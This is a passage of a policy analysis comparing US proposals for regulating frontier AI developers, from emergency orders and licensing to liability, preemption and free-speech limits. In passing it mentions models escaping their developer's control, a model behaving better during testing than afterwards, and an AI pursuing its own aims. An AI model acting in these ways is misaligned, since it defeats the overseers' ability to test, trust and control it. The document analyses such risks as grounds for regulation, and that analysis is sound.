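The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary stop any frontier developer from developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute by helping somebody make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

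The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk broadly, as a "present or impending" one, so the Secretary could argue that the risk exists today even if any deaths are a year away.

An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent.
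2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must disclose the information behind the order, show that adequate evidence supports it, and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new findings.
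4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Anthropic had none of these protections when it received 90 minutes' notice in June. But under this bill, the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary appoints, would judge the Secretary's own order, and no court could review a provisional order unless the developer raised a constitutional claim. The June controls lasted eighteen days, so similar controls under the bill could begin and end before any judge considered whether the evidence justified them.

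The bill tries to prevent officials from using other laws to avoid its procedure. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the emergency order as the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers only restrictions imposed for that reason, so a Secretary who cited foreign espionage could say that it did not apply. Lutnick's June letter did not explain why its restriction was necessary. The clause would also do little about a mere request, such as the one OpenAI received before it launched GPT-5.6. A company could sue over such a request, but probably would not if it had just chosen to cooperate.

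The emergency order resembles the power the British Board of Trade gained in 1842 to postpone the opening of an unsafe railway for a month at a time. Both are temporary and depend on safety rather than on whether the public needs the service. However, an inspector visited every new railway before it opened, while this bill lets a developer release a model without waiting for an inspection.

### Anthropic's draft and the judge

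In June, OpenAI and Anthropic published policy proposals, titled "Advanced AI Framework" in Anthropic's case and issued as a blueprint in OpenAI's. Anthropic later turned its framework into a draft bill. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the company confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the text.

According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Evaluators registered with Commerce would review them regularly and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The June framework covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The spending threshold would cover a rich company with no sales,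 which the FRONTIER Act leaves in its lowest tier.

The draft would let the Commerce Department suspend a model only with the approval of a federal judge in Washington, and would bar every other agency from suspending one. The harm would have to reach the same level as in the FRONTIER Act, 50 people or $1 billion, but the risk would have to be near-term and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control. A model that helped someone build a chemical weapon would apparently not be covered.

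This is close to what the Supreme Court required in *Freedman*, that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court. But Maryland's censors saw every film before the public did and could refuse a licence, while Commerce might learn that a model is dangerous only after the model's release, from an evaluator's warning.

The draft is also narrower than the aviation-style power to block dangerous models that Amodei had called for in early June. The Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to certify an aircraft that fails a test, even if a crash is not imminent. However, nobody has a test of a model's safety as good as the tests for aircraft, which is a reasonable argument for seeking a court order only in the gravest cases.

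Anthropic also has an obvious interest in limiting a power that Commerce used against it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It is clearly weaker on stopping models, but it is stronger on who gets a neutral hearing before losing the right to sell a product.

The AI Kill Switch Act, as its title suggests, also concerns shutting systems down. Any such power is limited in practice because a developer can switch off a model running on its own computers, but not other people's copies once it has published the weights.

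### Permission to operate

On 1 October, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released the outline of a National AI Charter Act, which would go much further. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A new National AI Charter Authority would charter smaller companies. Every charter would come up for reapproval after ten years.

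The conditions cover much more than safety. A company could own AI infrastructure, such as data centres, or AI systems, but not both. It could not operate in search or social media, or own a bank. Its board would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist, and its executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release.

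Jayapal modelled her plan on the supervision of national banks, and Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, cited banks, drug makers and nuclear operators in endorsing it. Agencies approve those businesses today, but for the largest companies the framework is closer to the bank charters that New York's legislature granted before 1838, when promoters offered legislators free shares and the ruling party rewarded its friends. The ten-year limit would give legislators regular chances to extract favours from companies that already had charters.

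Unlike a special charter, which gave its owners privileges such as limited liability or a monopoly of tolls, Jayapal's charter would mostly impose duties. It could still become a valuable privilege if Congress approved few companies. The $1 billion threshold also creates an odd incentive, because a company's value depends on what investors last paid for its shares. A successful fundraising round could therefore move a company from an agency's supervision to a vote in Congress.

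Her framework does not yet define "AI company". Under a broad definition, a retailer that trains its own software might need a charter, and would then have to give up its retail business.

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines a ban with authorisation, as did New York's restraining acts, which made banking illegal unless a statute authorised it. Those acts protected banks that already had charters, but a ban that applied to every developer would protect none of them until the first authorisation. Under any such law, delaying an application has the same effect as refusing it, as World Airways found when it applied to the Civil Aeronautics Board.

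### Early access, industry standards and lawsuits

Other proposals are meant to improve safety without requiring a licence. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency access to models before release. The licenser of 1637 also received an early copy of each book, but he could forbid its printing. Access alone would not give the agency that power. It could still lead to de facto licensing, because officials who have seen a model early are well placed to ask its developer to delay its release.

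Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body. The Stationers' Company also policed its own trade, and its officers had a commercial reason to pursue competitors. A body that wrote tests but did not decide who could enter the industry would have less opportunity to pursue competitors. Industry funding would not necessarily compromise such a body, since drug companies' fees also help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews.

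Trahan has also drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Like the liability rule for the ferry, this is general law that applies after harm has occurred. A bipartisan group of senators has asked for more, including criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

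Lawsuits work well for harms that a company can pay for, such as the cost of repairing a network after an AI agent breaks into it. They are less useful against a disaster whose damages exceed the developer's assets. But the CLAIM Act could fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act. If a licensed evaluator carelessly approved a dangerous model, people harmed by the model could rarely sue the evaluator, so they would need a realistic claim against the developer.

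### One model and two evaluators

Suppose one of the largest developers is ready to release a model that is very good at biology, and two qualified evaluators, Archer and Bell, have tested it. Both expect it to save 50 lives a year by speeding up medical research. Archer calls the model dangerous and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody will use it to start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, an average of 100 deaths a year. Bell disagrees and thinks the safeguards reduce the chance to 1 in 100,000, an average of one death a year.

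**Under the FRONTIER Act**, the outcome depends first on whom the developer hired. If it hired Bell, it can publish its report and release the model. Archer can warn Commerce, which may order another assessment, but the developer does not have to wait for the result.

If the developer hired Archer, the unfavourable report goes to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting Archer's advice, although Commerce has to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If Archer believes the risk is imminent, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary, who may then stop the release. A court would ask only whether the final order was arbitrary or unlawful, so an order based on a licensed evaluator's findings would probably be upheld even if the judge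 found Bell more convincing.

**Under Anthropic's draft**, Archer would also report to Commerce within 72 hours if it considered the risk imminent. But Commerce would have to persuade a judge, who could hear from Bell as well. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year is frightening with so many lives at stake, but a judge might well decide that the risk is not near-term, so the model would probably go on sale.

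Under Jayapal's framework, neither evaluator could settle the matter. If the model counted as high-risk, the developer would have to demonstrate its safety in a government facility and wait for approval. An official who had Archer's report would find it hard to approve the model, for the same reason that book licensers were cautious.

If Archer is right, releasing the model would result in an average net loss of 50 lives a year, and if Bell is right, blocking it would result in a net loss of 49. These losses are almost equal, but an epidemic would prompt an inquiry, while nobody could identify the patients who died because a drug arrived late. The choice of procedure therefore matters most when the experts disagree, which is likely to be common while tests of dangerous capabilities remain immature.

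### A federal ceiling or a floor

The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the use of AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The clause would probably displace much of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The clause covers "artificial intelligence developers" of any size, but the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, so a court might have to decide whether a state could still regulate a small, specialised biology model. Governor Newsom had worried about such models when he vetoed SB 1047.

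On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws but keep those that protect the public better, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

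Companies want one rulebook because fifty sets of definitions are expensive to follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology firms, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the association's own economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on his assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a better argument from the association's president, Matt Schruers, who said at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. That is true in general, but the FRONTIER Act's main duties fall on companies that spend billions.

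A federal floor would create its own disputes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, while the federal bill gives them 72 hours, so California's deadline is weaker. If California's law also covered an incident that the federal bill left out, a court would have to decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole. Until it ruled, developers might have to follow both.

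### The proposals compared

The table below covers the mechanisms with the most detailed procedures. It lists the FRONTIER Act's evaluations and emergency orders separately because different people decide them.

| | FRONTIER Act: evaluation | FRONTIER Act: emergency order | Anthropic's draft | Jayapal's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced bill, under revision | Introduced bill, under revision | Private draft | Framework |
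| Who is covered | Very large developers | All frontier developers | The largest developers, by the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework | "AI companies", not yet defined |
| What triggers control | The company's size | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent grave harm from one of three causes | Operating at all; releasing a high-risk system |
| Who decides | A licensed evaluator that the developer hires | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more; a new authority for others |
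| Criterion | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risks | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | The same amounts of harm, in the near term | Charter conditions, and a demonstration of safety for high-risk systems |
| Deadline or duration | A report at least every six months | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Evaluators report within 72 hours | Reapproval every ten years |
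| Review | Commerce can order another assessment | Hearing before the Secretary, then a court | The judge decides from the start | Not set out |
| Stricter state law | Displaced in the July text; survives in Trahan's revision | Displaced in the July text; survives in Trahan's revision | Displaced in part | Survives |

### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses in November. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, so members have a political reason to pass some legislation.

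H.R. 9925 is the only proposal in the table that a member has introduced. It was still in committee in September, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first. Trahan can reintroduce her version in a House that her party controls, with or without Obernolte. If she went ahead without him, she would lose some Republican support that she may need later.

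Two further bills exist only as drafts. One is Trahan's liability bill. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar wrote the other, on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Thune leads the Senate's Republicans and Klobuchar is a Democrat, so their bill could matter more than the Democrats' new majority suggests. Jayapal's framework is further from becoming law because nobody has yet turned it into a bill. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee also published a framework, on catastrophic risks, on 7 October, the same day as Trahan's liability draft (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

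Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so even if every Democrat agreed, they would need four Republicans. President Trump can also veto a bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have. In March his administration asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with a floor that lets every state go further. A law that simply blocked the states would also struggle. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

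Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills.

A law on incident reports and outside audits has the best chance of passing, because the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and several state laws already require some version of them. The emergency power's chances are harder to predict. The administration would have to accept deadlines and court review for the kind of decisions it made in June without either, and many Democrats may hesitate to give more authority to a Commerce Secretary they intend to investigate.

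## Do the precedents apply to frontier AI?

The proposals before Congress differ over how much an official should be free to decide, as earlier laws on presses, banks and railways did. People who distrust licensing can build an argument from that history:

1. Officials and legislators who could choose the operators favoured their friends and kept newcomers out.
2. General statutes contained the harms at least as well.
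3. Frontier AI resembles the earlier activities in the ways that mattered.

Anyone who accepts all this should want Congress to publish rules for frontier developers and give officials little power to deny them licenses. The history needs qualifying, but most of the dispute is over whether AI is similar enough to the press, banks and railways.

### Favouritism and harm in the earlier industries

The evidence of favouritism and exclusion is strongest where somebody had to decide how many operators the public needed. New York's ruling party steered bank shares to its supporters, and the Civil Aeronautics Board granted none of 79 applications in a quarter of a century. Defenders of licensing can fairly reply that Massachusetts also chartered banks one at a time and let in almost everyone, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often approves a drug that competes with one already on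 sale. Neither had much reason to ration permission. An AI licence that depended only on safety would give officials fewer excuses to ration than one that depended on the national interest, but if they had no clear test of safety, they could still ration without admitting it.

General statutes worked well when legislators knew what caused the harm and could name a remedy. Congress could require every railroad to fit automatic couplers, and it could require banks to back their notes with federal bonds, which made the notes safe whoever owned the bank. This approach was less suited to medicines. An FDA officer's doubts kept thalidomide off the American market. Congress could have required a list of tests without requiring approval, but that would not by itself have kept the drug out.

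The disasters in these industries were small enough for legislators to learn from. For example, Parliament ordered better brakes within three months of the Armagh railway crash. Supporters of AI licensing fear that the first AI disaster could be so large that it would be too late to learn from it.

### When the developer cannot pay

A law that applies only after harm has occurred relies on the threat that whoever caused it will have to pay. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, the economist Shavell (1984) analysed when that threat makes people careful enough and when a safety standard would do better.

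In his model, a firm can reduce the chance of an accident by spending money on care. Society gains whenever another dollar of care reduces expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) by more than a dollar. A firm that faces only liability considers just what it expects to pay, which may be less than the expected harm because victims may not sue or the firm may run out of money. A regulator can require the firm to take care but has imperfect information about the risk, so a single standard will be too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

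Shavell concluded that neither standards nor lawsuits are necessarily better and that society generally gains by using both. Standards restrain firms that have little to lose, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the most dangerous firms a reason to do more than the standards require.

His companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), identifies four considerations in choosing between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Frontier AI developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But the victims of an epidemic might never learn that a model had helped to start it, and no company could compensate them all, which favours regulation. Running costs matter less than usual, because officials would have few companies to supervise.

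Suppose a new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1,000 billion disaster in its first year. A precaution costing $2 billion would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent. The developer has $50 billion of assets and no insurance.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone | $10bn | $2bn | $8bn |
| Expected payment by the developer | $0.5bn | $0.1bn | $0.4bn |

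The precaution is worthwhile for society because it costs $2 billion and saves $8 billion. It would save the developer only $0.4 billion, so a developer that cares only about money would skip it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied parties in this position, who cannot pay all the damages they are liable for.

The precaution lowers the chance of disaster by 0.8 percentage points, so it pays for itself only if the developer has at least $250 billion in combined assets and insurance to lose. If victims had only a 50% chance of winning in court, that minimum would be $500 billion.

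A developer with $50 billion has little reason to insure against claims it could never pay, so the law would have to compel it. Suppose the law required another $200 billion of cover and insurers charged exactly the expected cost. The premium would be $2 billion without the precaution and $0.4 billion with it. The $1.6 billion saved on the premium, plus the $0.4 billion saved on the developer's own assets, would just cover the cost of the precaution. But insurers would have to check that the developer had taken the precaution, which is much of a regulator's job. A company that could not find an insurer would have to leave the industry, like the boatman who could not post a £50,000 bond.

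The example probably exaggerates how careless the most valuable companies would be. In a bankruptcy, owners lose their future profits as well as the company's present assets, so the owners of a developer worth $300 billion would have enough at stake to pay for this precaution. The owners of a new company with little of value besides a dangerous model would not, and California's law and the FRONTIER Act exempt companies with low revenue from most of the duties they impose.

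The example shows why the law might require a precaution before the harm happens, but not why an official should have discretion, since a statute could require every developer of such a model to spend the $2 billion.

### What a licensor's mistakes cost

A licensor could also insist on the precaution, and might notice a danger the statute doesn't cover. But licensors make mistakes too. Suppose the same model is worth $30 billion to its users in the first year. If the licensor requires the precaution and approves the model at once, society is $6 billion better off than with no licence requirement. Each week of delay costs users almost $0.6 billion, so a delay of a little over ten weeks cancels the gain. A refusal that lasts all year costs $26 billion, which is the $30 billion of benefits less the cost of the precaution and the $2 billion of remaining risk.

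These losses are smaller if users can switch to a similar model, as they often can when several developers are close in capability. They are larger if the model would have helped people defend themselves, for instance by fixing software flaws before attackers found them.

The licensor also has to know the risk. If the chance of disaster was only 0.1 per cent to begin with, the precaution could save at most $1 billion and would waste at least another billion. If it was 5 per cent, even a year's delay might be worth the cost. All these results depend on probabilities that nobody can yet measure.

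### Approval without reliable tests

Carpenter and Ezell examined whether drug-style approval could work for frontier AI. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing plus an official's veto, and argue that each strengthens the other. The regulator can insist on good tests because the company cannot sell without approval, and the test results give the regulator grounds for a decision. A drug company also wants to keep the regulator's trust because much of its profit comes from new drugs, which will need approval later.

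They list the conditions that make this possible for medicines and find that AI meets them poorly:

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product that stays the same | A particular molecule | Developers and customers keep changing models with more training or added software |
| Known companies | A sponsor submits each application | The main developers are known, but many other firms adapt and deploy their models |
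| Risks that tests can measure | Large trials estimate the rate of known harms, such as liver damage | No established signs warn of a catastrophe |
| Tests that outsiders can see | Hospitals, funders and regulators know about trials | Developers may not document or disclose internal tests |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers and doctors deal in recognised products | Large training runs need conspicuous amounts of computing power, but small or foreign projects may escape notice |

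The hardest problem is that the risks can't be measured. With a drug, researchers usually know which organs to watch and can count how many patients fall ill. With AI, even someone who can list the possible disasters may be unable to estimate their probabilities, and the list may be incomplete. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, with the stress tests that financial firms ran before 2008. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than it does afterwards.

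Carpenter and Ezell also ask whether large training runs should need approval in advance, because a thief can use an unreleased model, whereas an abandoned drug can be stored without harming anyone. A regulator would then have to decide when there is least to test.

They do not rule out that approval could work. The drug regime took most of a century to develop. A federal act of 1906 let officials inspect medicines and remove them from the market but gave them no veto over new ones. Officials and scientists learned how to run trials before Congress made companies prove that their drugs worked. European drug regulators were once laxer than the FDA and later became stricter, so countries do not always compete by lowering their standards.

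Governments could therefore keep several parts of drug regulation without the veto. They could require tests, collect reports of harm and withdraw dangerous products. Such powers still need enforcement. By 2013, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008. The incident reports now required in California and Europe might supply some of the experience an AI regulator would need.

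Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning gradually has a weakness, because the worst kind of accident might leave no chance to use the lesson. They also warn officials against imposing the harshest restriction merely because someone can imagine the end of the world. Even with both warnings, there is still no method for deciding when a model is safe enough.

### Can a law for five companies be general?

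Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimated in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Their sample rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rule names no firms, but any member of Congress could identify most of those it would cover.

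Legislators sometimes use general words to single somebody out. Germany's 1902 tariff set a special duty on brown or dappled cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level that spent a month each summer above 800 metres, a description that fitted Swiss cattle. The spending rule is more defensible, because research spending is related to the danger and a company can join or leave the class by changing its budget. Hayek accepted laws for a particular group if people both inside and outside it thought the distinction justified. Anthropic's draft bill would regulate only the largest developers, so at least one company inside the class seems to accept the distinction.

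American courts have upheld some laws that apply to very small classes. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a statute about Richard Nixon's presidential papers and called him "a legitimate class of one". Mark and Scher (2025) think limits on releasing models are unlikely to violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection (*Governing AI R&D*). But in 1983 the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. An exemption left only eleven publishers paying in the tax's first year, and the Court objected partly because a government could use such a tax to punish a few papers. If AI models count as a means of speech, a law that applies to a narrow class could face the same objection.

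Free banking let in hundreds of small bankers whom New York's legislature had kept out. Frontier AI has only a small number of companies, and abolishing a licence should add far fewer than hundreds more, because Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

The danger of favouritism, however, is greater in such a small industry. An official who delays one of five competitors helps the other four, and officials who amend a spending threshold know which company the change will affect. General wording therefore gives less protection, so it matters more that officials publish their reasons and that a court can review them.

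A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and company law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that officials watching so few companies would probably notice. They admit that the rule has a more serious gap, for which they have no good answer. If dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers, a rule for the biggest spenders would miss those developers.

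### Emergencies and secrets

Congress often takes years to pass a law, and even an agency that already has authority can take so long to write a rule that developers could release several new models in the meantime. Mark and Scher describe the American procedure for an important regulation. The White House budget office may take up to 90 days to review the draft. The public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or as long as 180 days if the rule is complex, and the final version may need another 90-day review. If every review takes its full time, the rule takes between seven months and a year, not counting drafting. Approval of a standard questionnaire for companies can take another 208 days before its own final review.

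Agencies can already move faster by skipping the public comment stage for "good cause". Courts accepted this when aviation officials tightened the rules on pilots' certificates after the attacks of September 2001. But a court blocked the rule requiring masks on public transport during the Covid-19 pandemic, partly because health officials had used the exception improperly.

When somebody discovers a danger that existing rules don't cover and that could spread within days, an official needs to act before legislators can pass a statute. A newly discovered way around a released model's safeguards might be such a danger. This justifies an order that lasts until legislators, or at least a judge, can consider the evidence, but not a permanent power to approve every release. Congress can also authorise emergency orders beforehand and limit them, as the FRONTIER Act would.

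Mark and Scher doubt that any agency now has authority to license frontier models. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher think general AI licensing would plainly be such a matter.

Secrecy has a similar limit. An official may have to hide a security flaw until engineers fix it, but can still show the evidence to a judge in private and publish it later. Mark and Scher also consider a much broader kind of secrecy, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which research on nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government.

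The magazine *The Progressive* tested this rule in 1979, when it planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information. AI research would be harder to keep secret, because a nuclear programme also needs rare materials that the government can guard. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a prior restraint. The government would then have to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

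### Licensing and free speech

Requiring a licence to release a model raises a different question from banning the publication of research, because a model is partly a machine. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not its weights. They rely mainly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, a computer scientist who needed a government licence to publish his encryption program. The courts treated source code, which programmers write and read, as a form of expression. Mark and Scher compare a model's weights to object code, which instructs a computer and is unreadable to almost everyone. The comparison is reasonable, but the case never reached the Supreme Court and binds no other court.

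They also expect courts to protect what people write with a model's help, since a person who asks a chatbot to draft a pamphlet is still the one speaking. They doubt that a model itself has any right to speak. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that AI-generated content is protected speech under current doctrine despite its documented harms. A court could accept this argument and still allow a licence for weights, but it would probably strike the licence down if officials used it to control what models say about politics.

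Even if models count as speech, Mark and Scher think licensing could survive as an administrative prior restraint, provided it had clear standards and the safeguards the Supreme Court required for film censorship. A framework with secret criteria would probably fail that test.

A court would then ask what the licence controls. If officials test whether a model can break into a computer, they can argue they are regulating what it does, and would need to show only an important public interest. If they test whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon, they are judging what it says, and the government would have to show a compelling interest and restrict little more than necessary.

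Mark and Scher think it could do so for biological weapons. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher are less sure that a court would be persuaded by the risk of a model escaping human control, which may seem too speculative. The constitutional case for licensing therefore depends on much the same evidence as the case for drug-style approval.

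### Developers, releases and uses

Arguments about "regulating AI" often combine three kinds of control. Governments can supervise the companies that build models, decide which models those companies may release, or regulate what people do with the models.

| Object of control | What it can deal with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Theft, careless staff, internal use, risks from several models together | Dangerous models made by small companies |
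| The release | Dangers that tests can find before copies spread | Theft before release and changes afterwards |
| The use | Fraud, discrimination or malpractice, whoever built the model | Faults from training that users cannot detect |

Ball and Ramakrishnan favour supervising developers, whom they compare to banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by managing it badly. An AI company can do the same by failing to guard its systems. A rule about individual models might not apply if an employee sabotaged the company's safety equipment or a foreign government stole an unpublished training method.

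They also explain why it is hard to define a dangerous model. Shortly before the veto of California's SB 1047 in September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that did better at mathematics and programming than many larger ones. It would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold of 10^26 calculations. A public, precise threshold can therefore still cover the wrong models, and raising or lowering it does not solve the problem, because a model can also improve when given more time to work on each question. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the calculations used to produce artificial training data.

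If the rule applied to developers rather than to individual models, officials would not need to decide whether each update counted as a new model. The rule could require any company above the spending threshold to report regularly on dangerous capabilities it had found in the models it was building.

The case for checking the release itself is strongest when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A licensing law would overlook this difference if it treated publishing the weights the same as releasing a model that stays on the developer's own computers.

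Most earlier general laws governed activities with many participants. Using AI resembles those activities more than developing it does, because thousands of employers, doctors and programmers use models. Courts also already know how to deal with much of the harm these users might cause. But rules about use can also be badly written. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a 2025 Texas bill might have required an employer that advertised a job on social media to write an assessment of the website's algorithm. The bill named no company and gave no official the power to license employers, but it could have burdened far more people than a licensing requirement for five developers.

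### From full licensing to existing law

Under the fullest version of licensing that Mark and Scher describe, a developer would need approval to train a model, publish its weights and let customers use it over the internet, and would have to make its case for safety before development began. Nuclear companies similarly need permission to build a plant and to operate it. The argument for such early control is that governments usually act after a catastrophe, as the United States did when it created the federal aviation agency after a mid-air collision in 1956, but they might not get another chance if an AI system became more intelligent than people and pursued its own aims. Anyone who takes that risk seriously has good reason to want control before training, but licensing would reduce the risk only if officials could recognise such a system in advance.

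Others would rely on existing law. Carpenter and Ezell summarise libertarian writers' view that companies' own rules and ordinary lawsuits could deal with harms from AI. Judges can respond to actual injuries instead of legislating for imagined ones. This approach suits many harms from the use of AI, but the developer in the worked example would still skip its precaution.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to relying on lawsuits for different reasons. Telephone companies do not pay for every fraud committed by telephone, and he thinks developers should not pay for everything people do with a general-purpose intelligence. He argues that lawyers would often sue the richest company instead of the most careless one, and that judges and juries with no technical training would write the first safety standards. He also notes that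 only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims.

Ball distrusts a central regulator too, because doctors, lawyers and media companies could all lobby a single agency to slow the systems that threaten their work. Much of the lobbying against AI would then come from outside the industry, whereas airlines and truckers used licences to exclude direct competitors.

In 2023 the law professor Gillian Hadfield, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, proposed an intermediate design, a national registry of large AI models, so that governments would know what companies were building. A registry can be a general law if officials must accept every complete filing, but it becomes a licence if they can reject a filing because they dislike the model.

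Hadfield's other design, regulatory markets, gives most of the checking to private firms. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government license several private regulators. Each developer would have to choose one, but could switch to another that was cheaper or more efficient. Competition for customers might lead the regulators to invent better tests, but it might also make them lenient, so the government would have to judge their results.

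Ball adapted this idea by making it voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that met one body's standards could not be sued for harm caused by customers who misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To give developers a reason to avoid careless auditors, the commission could revoke a private body's licence, and every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection.

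The protection from lawsuits is the weakest part of the plan. In Shavell's model, liability and safety standards generally work best together, but Ball would remove much of the liability for developers that meet a standard. He suggests that legislators could limit full protection to harms below a limit, such as $500 million of damage. But a large developer can afford to pay for those harms, so the threat of lawsuits would otherwise give it a good reason to be careful. Above the limit, developers would be easier to sue but might be unable to pay.

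The small number of developers also makes it harder to revoke an auditor's licence. If two private auditors certified three companies each, revoking one auditor's licence over a single company's failure would expose half the frontier industry to lawsuits. Commissioners might leave a bad auditor in place out of concern for the other two companies.
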